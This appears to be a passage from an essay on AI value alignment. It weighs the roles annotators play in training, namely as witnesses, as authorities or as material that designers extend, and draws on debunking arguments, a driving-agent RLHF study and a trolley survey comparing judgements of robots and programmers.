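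The test uses facts about people, but not whether they disapprove of theft. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. The same manoeuvre can therefore pass the test there and fail elsewhere. Kim and colleagues call this combination *hybrid* alignment. The system learns what local drivers think and uses it as information, without assuming that they are right.

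*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses a more radical reason to distrust human values. If you believed that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discovered that someone had given you a pill designed to make you believe it, the belief could still be true, but you would no longer have good grounds for it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values lack justification in the same way, because they were shaped by natural selection, which favours reproduction, not moral truth.

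Some of these arguments are local, with targets such as favouritism towards one's own group or the belief that human interests matter more than those of other animals. Developers who accepted such an argument might give less weight to preferences that rest on the debunked belief. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that they succeed. But even an unsound argument can reasonably lower someone's confidence in a value, and a capable AI system could change its values in response to a bad argument.

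They doubt that ordinary RLHF would prepare a system for debunking arguments, because an adult with no training in them may judge everyday answers well and still respond to such an argument foolishly. They suggest using feedback to teach a system to seek a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action. They would also rather have it change its values too little than too much, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, and responding well wouldn't be enough to fix a system that was already dangerous. For example, a system that had learned to reject prejudice against other species as tribal might then discard the importance of friends and family.

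Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. Like averaging over annotators, this helps only if the members don't share their errors. Dale and Saad's example uses three copies of GPT-4 trained to take different moral positions, and these could easily share most of their mistakes because they come from the same model.

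### Principles need judgement and consent

People choose principles, interpret them and decide when they apply. The generalisation test shows how much this can matter. Suppose the daughter lies to her dying father because the truth would distress him and because he will believe her. If everyone with those reasons lied, dying parents would stop believing reassurances, so her lie fails the test. Now suppose she lies because he asked never to hear bad news and because he will believe her. If everyone lied only to parents who had asked for this, most parents could still trust their children, and those who had asked might still prefer not to know, so the lie seems to pass. Kim and colleagues say that the right description includes only what the person herself thinks justifies the act, but someone still has to judge what that is.

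A developer who uses debunking arguments needs the same kind of judgement. One such argument undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence, Greene's undermines deontological values, and global versions undermine all moral values. If she accepted a global argument, she would lose her grounds for the principles she meant to use to correct people. If she accepts only some of the arguments against particular values, she must already have a view about which values are worth keeping.

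Another objection is political. Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls hold that people who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about morality. Even if a company had found the true moral theory, it couldn't prove the theory to everyone, and building it into a system that millions of people use would impose it on those who reasonably reject it. On this view, developers should look for principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons, or for a fair procedure for choosing principles. Contractualism applies a related standard to individual acts. Coyne warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves these decisions to a small group of designers.

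But consent doesn't make a decision right, as the vote in Pennsylvania shows, and the people excluded from that vote had no say in it. Most defenders of legitimacy would therefore limit what a majority can decide, usually by appeal to basic rights. They still face a milder version of the problem they raised, since people also disagree about what those rights are, but broad agreement is much easier to reach on a short list of rights than on a complete moral theory.

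There is therefore a good case for using principles to challenge annotators' answers, but a weaker one for using them to replace those answers without telling anyone. If a verdict seems to rest on prejudice, developers can put that objection to the people who gave it and see whether they change their minds. Under extension, the developers can then keep or replace the verdict as they choose. Under authority, they could replace it only for a reason that the panel had agreed to be bound by, such as a right that the panel may not override.

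### Did the raters reward heroism?

A small experiment shows how easily the standard gets confused with the result. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driving agent to choose between keeping straight, swerving left and swerving right when it couldn't avoid a crash. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. A codebook defined the "utilitarian" answer to each as the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties. Two people from a college population then judged which outcome in each pair was more ethically appropriate, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to their judgements.

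With this feedback, the agent gave the codebook's answer in 42.5% of tests. When the researchers trained it on a hand-designed reward instead, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They report that the agent trained on human feedback chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios. They interpret this to mean that the raters rewarded heroism and that the agent "learned human ethics as humans practice it".

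The results don't support much of this. The codebook's answer was to swerve left in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the agent trained on feedback never did, so it couldn't have scored above 50%. A preference for heroism shouldn't favour one side of the road. The researchers also found that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the raters' choices, so a failure of training is at least as likely an explanation. And since the codebook counted only pedestrians, sacrificing a car's passengers to spare them should usually have matched its answer. The paper doesn't report how often the two raters themselves preferred self-sacrifice.

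Even if the raters did prefer heroism, 42.5% is a failure only if their job was to extend the codebook. The researchers chose people with no training in ethical theory so that they would express ordinary moral intuitions, but then scored the agent against a theory. In Coyne's terms, the project was self-defeating, because it chose annotators for one role and judged the result by the standard for another. Two people are also far too few to show what the public thinks, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody would accept their authority to make rules for everyone else.

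### A man, a robot and its programmers

An annotator's answer can also depend on whose conduct she thinks she is judging. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. Diverting it would save the four but kill another miner on a side track. Each participant read one of four versions, then said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

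| Whom people judged | Permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot much alike, since the gap in the last column could easily be chance. But mentioning the programmers made people less willing to approve of diverting the train. Compared with the plain robot, the share who said the programmed robot should divert it was 10.4 points lower, and the share who said the engineers should program it to do so was 13.4 points lower. Neither difference is likely to be chance. Compared with the repairman, the gaps were 4.8 and 7.8 points on what should happen, neither statistically significant, and about 9 and 8 points on permissibility, close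 to the usual threshold for significance. The evidence that people hold programmed robots to a stricter standard than humans is therefore weaker than the evidence that they hold them to a stricter standard than robots whose origin isn't mentioned.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may think that programming turns a tragic exception into a policy, or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' written reasons give some support to the second explanation. The main objection was that robots lack moral agency in 7.6% of answers about the plain robot and 12.4% of answers about the programmed one. A language model sorted the answers by theme, and the researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory.

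A majority approved of diverting the train in every version, so a system trained on majority verdicts would divert it whichever version annotators saw. But the advantage of diverting in a Bradley–Terry fit would fall from 1.31 for the plain robot to 0.63 for the engineers. A shift of this size could reverse the verdict on a more evenly balanced question.

Developers have a reason to ask annotators what an AI system should be trained to do, particularly if the annotators have authority over the system. An annotator who knows that people build AI systems has a more accurate picture of the decision than one who imagines a robot that nobody made. Coyne similarly suggests that asking whether a system should be able to produce an output treats annotators as decision-makers, while asking whether the output is offensive doesn't necessarily do so. However, the study described engineers who programmed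 a robot and didn't say whether they wrote explicit rules or trained it on data. People might judge training less strictly, because no engineer chooses each response.

People's answers also depend on whether they are asked what is permissible or what should happen. In all, 89 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen, and 43 said that it was permissible but shouldn't. Chen and Xie suggest that some of the 89 felt that saving the four outweighed the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. A single comparison would have recorded only half of that view.

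### Which answer counts when someone changes her mind?

The woman who chose silence in March, and honesty in June after sitting with her father through his illness, was sincere both times. Most reversals on moral dilemmas don't seem to be lasting changes of mind, so developers should first ask her again. If she still chooses honesty, what they should do with her new answer depends on her role.

Under extension, neither answer has special standing. The designers should keep the answer they would have given, and if they change their minds, they should replace the old labels even if every annotator has stayed consistent.

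If she is giving evidence about what is right, the better-informed answer should count for more, whichever came first. By June she had seen what her father wanted to know, which favours her June answer. For the participant in the kidney study who dropped features because she was tired, the earlier answer is better evidence. Someone who keeps changing her answer without learning anything new provides only weak evidence for either side. If the developers want to know what the community thinks, they should use the June answer for opinion in June and keep the March answer as an accurate record of opinion in March.

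If people's judgements count because they have authority, a person may change her mind without giving a reason that satisfies the designers. But a legislature's decision normally stands until it votes again. If a panel splits 51–49 and two members of the majority change sides, the verdict reverses. Updating the system after every such change would make it unpredictable, but never holding another vote would bind people to views they no longer hold. A sensible compromise is to set a date for the next vote and hold it earlier if many members ask.

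The cause of the change also matters differently depending on whether she is a witness or has authority. Suppose a chatbot persuaded her with a moving but one-sided story. If she is a witness, we should ask whether the story made her more accurate, which it may have done by accident. If she has authority, her new answer is suspect even if it is right, because the developers who wrote the chatbot's script have in effect decided for her.

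Coyne mentions a mixed role that avoids some of these difficulties, based on the philosopher David Estlund's account of juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because jurors are chosen at random. Jurors hear both sides before they vote, and their earlier opinions don't count. Annotators in this role would hear the case for telling the father and the case for silence, and developers would train on the answers they gave afterwards. Developers should collect those answers before showing annotators their earlier ones, since people often defend whatever choice they are told they made.
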